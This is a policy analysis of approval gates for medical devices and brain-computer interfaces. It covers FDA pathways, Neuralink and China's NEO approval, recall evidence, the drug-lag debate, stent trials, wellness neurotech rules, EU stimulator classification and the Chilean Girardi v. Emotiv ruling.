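De Novo classification is for a low- to moderate-risk device with no legally marketed equivalent. The company has to show that general rules, plus any special requirements for that type of device, are enough to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it moves the device out of class III and creates a new category in class I or II. Later makers can then use the 510(k) route, comparing their products with the first one instead of repeating much of the first company's work.

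IpsiHand, a brain-controlled brace that moves the fingers of stroke patients using electrodes in a headset, took the De Novo route in 2021. *Brain–Computer Interface-Controlled Exoskeletons in Clinical Neurorehabilitation* reports that the evidence came from a 12-week trial of 40 patients with no control group, and that side effects included minor fatigue, discomfort and temporary skin redness. A trial like that would be weak evidence for a permanent implant, because a patient who has trouble with an implant can't take it off like a headset.

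If a condition affects no more than 8,000 people in the United States, the maker of a device for it can instead apply for a humanitarian device exemption, which removes the requirement to prove effectiveness. The FDA has approved a deep brain stimulator this way. The exemption exists because few companies would pay for a full pivotal trial to reach such a small market.

Precision Neuroscience, an American BCI company, used the 510(k) route in April 2025 for one part of the system it hopes to sell, the Layer 7 Cortical Interface. This thin, flexible film has 1,024 electrodes and rests on the surface of the brain. A surgeon can insert it through a slit less than a millimetre wide and remove it later. The FDA allowed its use for up to 30 days, for purposes such as mapping the brain during surgery, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears Precision Neuroscience’s minimally invasive brain-computer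 interface implant*. By then Precision had tested the device in 37 patients, mostly for short periods during operations they were having anyway.

The time limit removes many of the hardest questions. The FDA's biological tests for a brain electrode include long-term poisoning and cancer only if it touches tissue for more than 30 days, which the agency's guidance counts as permanent contact. A film that comes out within a month also doesn't need electrodes or a battery that last ten years. Surgeons had used temporary electrodes on the brain for decades, for example to find where epileptic seizures begin, so there was plenty of experience with similar products. Because the claim is about recording and stimulating the brain, Precision did not have to show that a paralysed person could use the film to run a computer at home.

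For the same reasons, the clearance is weak evidence for the product Precision ultimately wants to sell. Thirty-seven short procedures cannot show whether the film still records clearly after two years, but they let the company start earning trust and collecting data. Co-founder Benjamin Rapoport said in a statement quoted by Fierce Biotech that decoding algorithms need vast amounts of data and that the clearance would greatly increase Precision's supply. A narrow first claim can therefore help produce the evidence for a broader one, as long as nobody treats clearance of the first as an endorsement of the second.

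### Neuralink's progress so far

Neuralink wants the broader claim from the start, for an implant that stays in place and lets people with severe paralysis control digital devices. The FDA rejected its first request for a human trial in 2022 and allowed a trial the following year, according to Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*.

Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours* attributes the refusal to safety concerns. The FDA does not normally publish its reasons for rejecting a trial, but a March 2023 Reuters report gave more detail. Current and former Neuralink employees told Reuters that the FDA was worried about the implant's lithium battery, the possibility that its tiny wires could move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging brain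 tissue.

If that account is right, the FDA was applying its guidance in the ordinary way when it refused. Under that guidance, makers should measure how hot a battery and its device get during a short circuit, and practise removing the implant in animals if the trial plan includes removal. The burden of proof was already on Neuralink at this stage. The FDA could refuse the trial without proof that the wires would move, as long as it found that the company had not yet dealt with that risk well enough to justify operating on volunteers.

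For the study that followed, Neuralink initially sought three participants aged 22 to 75 who had little or no use of their hands, and expected follow-up to end in 2031, according to VietNamNet's *Elon Musk tìm chọn 3 bệnh nhân thử nghiệm cấy chip não*. After threads pulled back from the brain of the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink changed how its software processed the remaining signals and then reported that his performance had improved, according to unwire.hk.

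An early feasibility study is meant to expose faults like this while only one person has the device. The repair was impressive, but although better software can make more of the signals it receives, it cannot recover a signal from an electrode that no longer touches the right tissue. Reviewers of the eventual application will want to know how often threads retract in later patients, whether the movement stops, and how many electrodes a person can lose before the implant is no longer useful.

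By September 2025, twelve people had Neuralink implants and had used them for more than 15,000 hours over a combined 2,000 days, Asianet Newsable reported. Use averaged about seven and a half hours a day, which is good evidence that people found the device useful. But 2,000 days across twelve people is an average of only five and a half months each, less than half the minimum follow-up that the FDA recommends. There were 21 participants by January 2026 and more than 30 by November.

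On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had allowed it to begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. The trial will enrol people severely paralysed by ALS and test whether they can control digital devices by thought. Neuralink says it will focus on "functional outcomes that improve independence in daily life" (quoted in Engadget, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, 2026). Participants need a reliable carer and should expect to take part for about 24 months. Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol or what result would count as success.

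The FDA has not approved Neuralink's implant for sale. The company may implant it only in people who join a trial, and it must still complete LINK, file for premarket approval and pass the review. If the FDA wants the full 24 months of data, even a participant who had joined on the day of the announcement would not finish until late 2028. With another 12 to 18 months for review, a decision would come in late 2029 or 2030. It could come sooner if the trial's main result is measured at one year and follow-up continues during the review.

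### China's approval of NEO

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approved the NEO implant on 13 March 2026, before any American company had begun a pivotal trial of a comparable device. Its maker, Neuracle, sought approval for a much smaller claim than Neuralink's, that NEO helps people close one hand with a powered glove. Its eight electrode contacts pick up less detail than the 1,024 channels of Neuralink's implant, but they rest outside the brain's membrane, so surgeons do not have to push anything into brain tissue.

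The approval covers adults aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck. They must also retain some upper arm function, according to Fierce Biotech's *China approves first brain-computer interface implant for paralyzed patients*. That condition makes sense because a glove that grips a cup is of little use to someone who cannot lift it to their mouth.

The trial selected patients in much the same way. Participants had to do very badly at gripping a ball or pouring water but still be able to bring a hand to the mouth, according to the trial's entry in the American register, which appears in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Clinical Trial to Evaluate the Safety and Efficacy of an Implantable*. Their injuries had to be at least a year old, and their condition stable for at least six months after standard treatment. The plan was to give the implant to all 32 patients, with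 no control group, and everyone knew who had the device.

All 32 patients in the trial of Neuracle's implant improved in grasping, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). The university's Huashan Hospital led the trial with other Chinese hospitals. Paradromics, an American competitor with little reason to overstate Neuracle's results, adds that the trial reported no serious adverse events related to the device.

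The lack of a control group matters less for testing whether the glove helps someone hold a cup, because researchers can compare the same person with and without it on the same afternoon. The hospital's report that some patients' own hand function recovered is harder to interpret without one. One patient trained for at least six hours a day, which might have helped him even without an implant. The requirement for a stable condition makes spontaneous recovery less likely, but only a comparison group that did the same training could separate the effect of the implant from that of the exercise.

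The short follow-up is also a weakness. Tundra Space's copy of the same register entry, last updated on 25 May 2025, still listed the main trial as not yet recruiting, so its patients must have had their implants for less than ten months when the NMPA approved NEO. The FDA's guidance would have called for at least a year. The 18 months that Paradromics mentions could apply only to patients from the earlier feasibility study, which had four. Neuracle could reasonably argue that electrodes outside the brain's membrane need less follow-up because they pose less danger to the tissue, but how long the implant keeps working is a separate question.

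NEO reached the market quickly partly because of China's special review procedure for innovative devices. To qualify, a company must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism and show that its main working principle is new to China. Reviewers then get involved early, give the company individual guidance and examine material as it arrives, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law. The trial's main results were planned for 31 December 2025, according to BiotechHunter's copy of the register entry. If Neuracle met that date, approval came only 72 days later, which would have been hard if reviewers had waited for a complete application.

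China's ordinary rules give reviewers 90 working days for the technical assessment of a class III device, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. The whole process takes longer in practice. Dhawan reports that devices in the special procedure took an average of 180 days in 2024, about half the standard time, and that the equivalent American average is just over 300 days at best. The two averages cover different mixes of devices, so they are poor evidence that Chinese reviewers would have handled Neuralink's implant faster.

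China has also made some early research easier to start. Since May 2026, a hospital can begin certain BCI studies after its own scientific and ethical review and registration with the National Health Commission. It doesn't need prior government permission, as an American company does through an IDE. Conventus Law stresses that a finished implant still needs NMPA approval as a class III device before it can be sold.

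Surgeons at Huashan Hospital performed the first implantation of NEO under a commercial prescription on 13 July 2026, four months after the device was approved, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026). The health insurance authority had assigned it a billing code within 48 hours of approval, but a code does not guarantee payment. Paradromics estimates the total cost at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $41,000 to $69,000, and says government insurance does not yet cover the device.

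Neuracle must now monitor and report harm, study the device in use, maintain a risk-management plan, and be able to trace and recall every implant. American makers of high-risk devices face many of the same duties, but an American premarket approval stays in force unless the FDA withdraws it. NEO's certificate lasts five years, and Neuracle must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires. By then the first trial patients will have had their implants for more than five years, and the NMPA can ask for long-term evidence that did not exist in March 2026.

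## What have approval gates achieved, and what have they cost?

Both sides in the debate over approval gates cite the FDA's record. The AI Now Institute points to the knowledge about drugs that firms produced because approval depended on it. Opponents point to the patients who died waiting for drugs to be approved. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against licensing AI models, describes these patients as being in an "invisible graveyard". A gate could easily produce both the knowledge and the deaths, but it is hard to measure how much of each.

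### Do stricter gates let through safer devices?

Researchers usually compare the FDA's routes to market by counting recalls. The agency ranks recalls by danger, and the top rank means using the device could cause injury or death.

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) examined 113 recalls in the most serious category from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices (71 per cent) had come through 510(k), where the maker compares its product with an older one. Only 21 had come through premarket approval (PMA), and eight had needed no review. Healio (2024) reported a similar share for heart devices, with 510(k) accounting for 71.3 per cent of the 157 that had recalls in this category between 2013 and 2022.

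These shares are less damning when compared with the number of devices that went through each route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, counted every device that came to market by either route over ten years and found about 91 clearances for each approval. If all devices had been equally likely to be recalled, 510(k) devices would have accounted for about 99 per cent of recalls.

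| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall by the end of 2019 | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Devices with a top-ranked recall | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues estimated that PMA devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate when only top-ranked recalls were counted. An earlier study found that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have a top-ranked recall. Which route has the higher recall rate depends on what counts as a device. The earlier study counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices over nine years, probably because it treated each approved modification as a new device, which made the recall rate for the strict route look tiny.

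Recall data also don't show that strict review makes devices dangerous, because the FDA sends the riskiest products through PMA. A pacemaker goes through PMA, for example, while a powered wheelchair takes the less strict route. The agency also watches PMA devices more closely after approval, so it has a better chance of finding their faults. Learning which route is safer would require sending the same device through both, and no recall database contains that comparison.

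Recalls are a rough measure of harm. Bayer withdrew Essure, a sterilisation implant with a troubled safety record, without a formal recall. DePuy's metal-on-metal hip had a recall of only middle severity, although Dubin and colleagues judge that it did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler whose recall was in the most serious class.

Comparing devices within a single route avoids some of these problems. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA approved through PMA between 2014 and 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of them had had a serious recall by July 2025. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the typical pivotal study had followed patients for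 only six to nine months. About 72 per cent of the recalls had causes that existed before sale, most often in the design, so a longer study might have caught some of them.

Devices tested in better trials had fewer of the most serious recalls. A third of the devices whose pivotal study had one group of patients and no control had such a recall, compared with 6 per cent of those with a control group treated at the same time. But most of the other features the researchers checked did not predict recalls, so a reviewer who had read all 193 files would have had little idea which devices would fail.

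One weakness of the lighter route is that a maker may compare its device with one that has already gone wrong. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that, of 156 cleared devices with the most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021, 56 had relied on an older device with the same class of recall, MedTech Dive reported. Under PMA, the trouble tends to come from later changes. Approved devices that their makers later modified were much more likely to be recalled, according to Cardiovascular Business' *How the FDA’s approval process puts the safety of heart patients*. Both problems arise when a regulator lets makers rely on its earlier decisions, and the FDA could tighten the rules for doing so without requiring a full trial of every device.

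### What medical AI has had to show

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the United States have come through 510(k) clearance, the lighter gate. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that the FDA's list held 1,614 authorisations up to the end of June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2 per cent) were 510(k) clearances and only 21 were premarket approvals. Some entries are new versions of the same product, so the list covers about 1,195 distinct devices. Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025.

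The number of these devices that have been tested depends on what counts as a test. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices. Of these summaries, 55.9 per cent reported a clinical performance study, 24.1 per cent stated that there was none, and the rest did not mention the matter. Many of the studies were retrospective, which usually means running the software on old scans whose diagnosis is already known. Such a test can show whether the software spots a tumour, but not whether patients do better because of it. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials.

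In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. The team searched through links on the FDA's own pages, so they will have missed any trials not linked there. Still, if they missed nine out of every ten, about 98 per cent of the devices would lack a trial mainly measuring patient outcomes.

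This is good evidence for AI Now's reading, though it does not prove that the devices are bad, and software that only sharpens an image hardly needs a trial that counts deaths. Drug firms run outcome trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them, whereas AI firms can usually get clearance without one, and almost none have run one. Hospitals may then have to learn how well the software works by using it. Epic's sepsis model, a warning system for a deadly reaction to infection, went into wide use without FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

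It is less certain whether testing before sale prevents recalls of AI devices. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for type of company, specialty and period of clearance.

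Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers had recalled 7.8 per cent of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. Most of the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical device, they estimated a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Whether the product included hardware mattered much more. Makers had recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1 per cent of software sold alone. They can recall a scanner, for example, for an electrical fault unrelated to its algorithm.

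### New drugs after 1962

The longest-running debate about the drawbacks of approval gates concerns the 1962 law that required American drug firms to prove that their products work. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman found that firms had introduced about 40 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman also tested whether the new law had the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if the old law had let in many such drugs, doctors would have stopped prescribing them after trying them, and drugs launched before 1962 would have lost sales faster than those launched later. He found little sign of this. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

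Critics disputed both halves of the calculation. New drugs were becoming scarcer in other countries too, including some that had not changed their laws in the same way. In 1978 the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs for a given amount of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Peltzman had blamed the law for nearly all of the American decline, but given the British figures, it probably explains a smaller though still substantial share.

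His measure of benefit is flawed because doctors can go on prescribing a useless drug for years when many patients get better anyway. The 1962 law also required the FDA to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on safety evidence alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, almost a third, which had not been apparent from sales figures.

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, are the standard example of deaths caused by delayed approval. The FDA approved the first, propranolol, in the late 1960s, about three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for angina and high blood pressure until well into the 1970s. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites expert estimates that these delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

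The delay in approving beta-blockers very likely led to deaths, but the estimates of how many are unreliable. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes not on its label, so patients with angina could get propranolol years before the FDA endorsed that use. The large trials that settled whether beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack did not report until the early 1980s, so the estimates for the 1970s rely partly on knowledge that nobody had at the time. William Wardell, the pharmacologist who made the "drug lag" famous, estimated that practolol, one of the delayed drugs, could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol, which the United States had never approved, damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its British maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

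The people who lose from a delay are sometimes visible. In 1988 more than a thousand patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters for access to experimental AIDS treatments, and the agency later created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. The patients could organise because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. Most of Peltzman's missing drugs were abandoned in the laboratory, so their future patients could not have organised in the same way.

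### The price of going first

Approval costs more for the company that makes the first medical device of its kind. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company in a new category of high-risk device spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the next entrant. The first drug of its kind, by contrast, tends to be approved slightly faster than later ones. Fierce Biotech reported that Stern put the cost of the device delay at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Small private companies made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the pioneering ones, which is consistent with the delay deterring them.

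In Stern's data, which cover approvals from 1977 to 2007, technical novelty had little to do with the time under review. Much of the extra delay came from uncertainty about procedure. An earlier version of the study, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 per cent once the FDA had set out what an application should contain. That part of the delay does not make devices safer, and a regulator can remove it by writing down its requirements early. The FDA did this for brain implants in its 2021 guidance, so Neuralink and its rivals may wait less than the pioneers in Stern's study did.

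Recent review times still differ by route. For AI-enabled devices authorised up to 2024, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* gives a median of 134 days for a 510(k), 264 for De Novo classification and 349 for premarket approval, although only four devices had taken that last route. The fees differ even more. In the financial year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged $26,067 to review a standard 510(k) and $579,272 for a premarket approval application, with large discounts for small firms. Even the larger fee is small compared with Stern's $94 million, which goes on trials and on paying staff while the company has nothing to sell.

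The economist Parker Rogers compared types of device that the FDA had moved to a lower risk class with types that stayed where they were. In the reclassified types, innovation and the number of new firms rose and harm to patients fell, perhaps because firms with a lighter review are easier to sue and so take more care. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of this work, estimates the forgone benefits at up to $55 billion a year if the same held for all 2,500 types of device now in the middle risk class.

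This is some of the best evidence for the opponents' reading, because it follows the same types of device under two rules. But the FDA chose which types to move, presumably those it had come to trust after years of use. The result is a good reason to relax gates as experience builds up, but it is much weaker evidence about a product that no one has used before. The $55 billion also depends on the assumption that every other type would respond the same way.

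### What the extra testing of stents was worth

In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015, revised 2018) measured both the knowledge and the delay that approval gates produce for coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery. Between 2004 and 2013, a maker could sell a stent in the European Union once a private notified body had certified its safety and performance. In the United States, the maker also had to show the FDA that the stent was effective, which usually took a large randomised trial.

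| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on the market at one time, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Share with a published trial before sale | 20% | 86% |
| Typical number of trial patients | 280 | 1,313 |
| Typical total trial time | 19 months | 28 months |

American patients waited an average of ten months longer than Europeans for the stents that reached both markets, and 17 months longer for the more advanced drug-coated ones. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States. Opponents of strict gates are right about losses of this kind, which can be measured in the case of stents.

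To learn whether the trials informed doctors, Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents that European hospitals were buying at the same time. Both had met the same European requirements, but only one group was also going through American trials. If the trials taught doctors something, use of the stents on trial should have shifted as results came in and stabilized as doubt cleared. As expected, average use of these stents rose over two years, and the measure of instability in their use fell by more than half. Use of the stents with no American trial hardly changed.

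The CoStar stent had looked promising in small early studies and was already on sale in Europe when a large American trial found it less effective than its rivals. Its European market share then collapsed. Europeans had learned this from a trial required for American approval, not European approval. Grennan and Town found almost no evidence that doctors learned the same things from ordinary use, since nobody systematically linked stents to patient outcomes.

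They then built a model of the market to weigh this knowledge against the delay and cost of trials. Europe would have gained 5 to 8 per cent in total surplus (roughly, the value to patients and hospitals plus the makers' profits) by requiring trials at least six months longer. The stricter American rules were statistically indistinguishable from the best ones the model could find, so in this market the extra testing was worth the delay.

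Applying the figure to other products would be rash, because heart specialists follow trial results closely and each new stent was a variation on a well-known device. Grennan and Town also looked hard for an unsafe stent on the European market and found none, so their estimate covers the value of learning which stents work best but not the value of stopping a dangerous product. They also considered monitoring after sale as an alternative to longer trials. If it could teach doctors as much as a trial does, at no extra cost, the gain would be 19 per cent. That is an upper limit, but it is large enough to suggest that regulators have neglected what they could learn after approval.

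### When the maker disappears

A device can win approval, work as its maker claimed, and still fail its patients. Second Sight, a Californian company, made the Argus II, an implant for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. A camera on a pair of glasses sent signals to 60 electrodes in the eye, and the wearer saw patterns of light. The FDA approved it in 2013 under the humanitarian exemption, so the company did not have to prove that it was effective. The company had tested the implant in 30 people, and five years after surgery 24 of them still had a working implant.

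Second Sight stopped making its Argus II retinal implant in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and in 2020 it ran short of money and laid off most of its staff. More than 350 people worldwide had the company's retinal implants. In 2022 *IEEE Spectrum* reported that they could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. If the glasses or the processor broke, a patient could permanently lose the artificial vision while the electrodes stayed in the eye.

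Something similar had already happened with NeuroVista's brain implant, which warned of epileptic seizures and depended on a custom handheld device. Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025) recount in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* that when the company went bankrupt, nobody could keep the implants working properly for long. They recommend that makers design BCIs to last at least 12 to 15 years and to take wireless updates through common devices and standards such as Bluetooth. That would make it easier for someone else to maintain the implants after a company fails, provided they can get its software and designs.

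A stricter trial would not have helped the people with an Argus II, because the FDA's standard covers whether a device is safe and works, not whether its maker is financially sound. The conditions that follow an approval don't protect patients from a company's collapse either, because a company with no staff cannot investigate a fault, report an injury or send a replacement part.

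## Must neurotechnology sold without medical claims pass any gate?

The FDA's approval routes apply to medical devices, and whether a product is one depends largely on what its maker sells it for. Under American law, equipment is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. A company that sells an EEG headset for detecting epileptic seizures therefore has to go through the FDA, while another company can sell a headband with the same sensors as a meditation aid without submitting anything to the agency.

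Most neurotechnology firms now sell to consumers. Their number grew from 41 in 2014 to 153 in 2024, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril in wellness neurotech*, and more than a third offer help with needs such as sleep, stress or concentration. *Consumer neurotech* (Bernáez Timón, 2026) reports that 64 per cent use EEG. People interviewed by the Regulatory Horizons Council argued that the line between medical and non-medical products is often only a matter of wording, which gives makers some freedom to avoid the device rules through how they describe a product.

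### A meditation headset in the United States

The current American policy is the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. The agency does not intend to check whether a product complies with device law, including the rules on review before sale, if the product is low risk and its maker intends it only for general wellness. Wellness claims include relaxation, better sleep, concentration and learning. A product is not low risk if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could injure people without specific controls.

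The policy doesn't mention EEG, but a headset that records through the scalp and is marketed to help people relax very likely meets both conditions. Small changes to the marketing claim or the hardware would change that.

| Product and claim | Does the policy cover it? |
|---|---|
| EEG headset that helps people relax | Very likely |
| The same headset, sold to improve concentration | Very likely |
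| The same headset, sold to help treat an anxiety disorder | No, because the claim is medical |
| The same headset, with a warning that the user's brain activity looks abnormal | No, because the warning resembles a diagnosis |
| Headset that passes a current through the scalp to improve memory | No, because electrical stimulation is not low risk |

This is mostly a statement of how the FDA plans to use its powers, and the agency could change those plans. Part of the exemption is firmer, because in 2016 Congress removed software for a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The headset's meditation app may therefore be outside the FDA's reach by law, while the agency is only choosing not to regulate the headband.

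The 2026 revision expanded the policy's coverage of wearables that use sensors on the skin to estimate values such as blood pressure. The FDA had been in a dispute over this with WHOOP, which makes a wrist strap, according to Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*. Such products now qualify if they avoid medical uses and the maker has validated any values that resemble clinical ones. The maker can do the validation itself, and the policy does not require it to send the results to anyone, so no reviewer sees the evidence before sale.

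The FDA lets some wellness products mention a disease. One example is an app that teaches relaxation, which "may help living well with migraine headaches" as part of a healthy lifestyle. But the FDA's passage on products with sensors rules out references to specific diseases, so a headset maker would take a risk by copying the app's wording.

The FDA warns that coverage by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or that it works. The agency doesn't have to check whether a headset detects calm or only the relaxation of forehead muscles, which also produce electrical signals. The questions about risk don't cover where the recordings go. General consumer protection law still applies, but *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* reports that no country is known to have special rules for non-medical devices that only read brain activity.

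### Brain stimulators in the European Union

In the EU, brain stimulators sold without medical claims can still fall under the Medical Devices Regulation. Its Annex XVI covers listed products that work like medical devices but have no medical purpose, including equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to modify brain activity. According to *From speculation to regulation* (Rethwilm, Litschel and colleagues, 2026), the annex closes a loophole in the medical rules. Before the regulation took effect in 2021, a firm could sell what was technically a medical stimulator for well-being or mental performance under general product safety rules alone.

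Two further regulations followed in December 2022. One set common specifications, which are shared requirements for managing risk and ensuring safety. These have applied since June 2023, according to Donawa's *EU Commission publishes MDR Article XVI Common Specifications*. In the other, the European Commission (2022) moved non-medical brain stimulators from class I, the lowest risk class, to class III, the highest. A notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state, must now examine them before sale. With very few exceptions, the maker must also run a clinical investigation.

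A reviewer should tolerate less risk from a stimulator for healthy people than from a treatment. A healthy customer who cannot buy a memory headset loses little, so *B* in the formula for the standard of proof is small. The Commission reasoned similarly when it said that products without a medical purpose should pose little or no risk.

But the size of *L* matters too, and the Commission had poor evidence about it. Under the regulation, it may move a product to a higher class only on the basis of new scientific evidence or information from market monitoring. Six member states had asked for the change in July 2022 and cited five sources, most about ethics and policy. Rethwilm and colleagues traced all twelve side effects named in the new rule to two overlapping ethics publications from 2014. The five sources linked only five of the twelve side effects to the kinds of stimulator the rule covers.

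They linked six side effects, including fatigue and irritability, at least partly to neurofeedback, in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Neurofeedback typically uses an EEG headset, which applies no current and so falls outside Annex XVI. The Commission thus justified its strict gate for brain stimulators partly by citing side effects attributed to neurofeedback, which it left ungated.

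PlatoScience, a Danish maker of stimulators, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Proposal for a solution on the decision of the European Commission* found that the Commission had checked whether its sources supported the member states' request, but not whether those sources reflected the latest research. The Commission had also held its four-week consultation in the summer and not published the list of sources, so specialists could not challenge them. In reply, the Commission promised to ask its scientific committee on health risks for an opinion and then decide whether to act.

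In its preliminary opinion, the committee found strong evidence that stimulation is safe when professionals supervise it and follow the latest guidelines, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Public consultation*. It found little information about non-medical use and raised concerns about people stimulating their own brains at home with do-it-yourself equipment. The consultation closed in February 2026, and the opinion was still preliminary when Rethwilm and colleagues published in August. Non-medical stimulators remain in class III. The European Parliament's health committee backed a wider reform of EU device law on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, but the reform is not yet law.

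The preliminary opinion gives some support to a gate for home use, because a good safety record in clinics is weak evidence that unsupervised customers will be safe. It gives much less support to putting the devices in the highest risk class. Rethwilm and colleagues would prefer rules that consider the user's competence and the likelihood of each harm. They also report fears that the present rules will hold back basic research, since laboratories used to buy stimulators sold without a medical purpose.

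The EU could extend the annex to other products. TechEthos (2023), an EU-funded project on the ethics of new technologies, recommended adding emerging non-medical neurotechnologies where a harmonised standard already exists for similar devices.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped start the reform, then bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headband made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. It arrived on 21 March 2022, according to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023). Girardi accepted the company's terms when he opened an account and again when he connected the headset. He was using the free licence, so he could not export his brain recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud.

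Girardi argued that this exposed him to hacking, surveillance and unauthorised use of his brain data. He asked the courts to make Emotiv delete the data and to stop sales in Chile until it changed its privacy policies. Emotiv replied that the Insight was not a medical device, that Girardi had expressly consented and that the risks he listed were hypothetical. It also said that it fully anonymised the data it used for research, and that Chile's data protection law did not cover the data because they were therefore statistics.

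When the Santiago Court of Appeals asked which approvals the Insight headset had needed, Chile's Public Health Institute answered that it required neither authorisation for sale nor registration, and the Ministry of Health agreed. The customs service said that the headset did need a customs certificate and that it had found none.

On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court overturned the lower court's decision and ruled for Girardi. It rejected Emotiv's argument about research data because Chilean law requires specific consent to scientific research, which customers do not give by accepting the headset's terms. Brain activity had once been entirely private, and only medicine had dealt with it, so the judges considered it absolutely necessary for the relevant authority to examine such technology before Chile allows its sale and use. They held that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to mental integrity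 and privacy, partly because no health authority had evaluated the headset.

In its reasoning, the Court came close to creating a deployment gate, because it treated selling the headset without prior examination as a violation even though the health authorities had said no examination was required. But it did not say what Emotiv should file or what standard the headset had to meet, and it did not identify a law that allowed the health institute to refuse a product with no medical purpose. Its order was much narrower. The Court required the health institute and the customs service to evaluate the headset under their existing powers, and Emotiv to delete the data from Girardi's use of it. It did not order Emotiv to stop selling the Insight or to rewrite its privacy policies.

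In 2024 the institute carried out the evaluation that the Court had ordered, and again looked at the product's purpose. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device and lay outside its ordinary jurisdiction, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use. The headset therefore did not need a health review.

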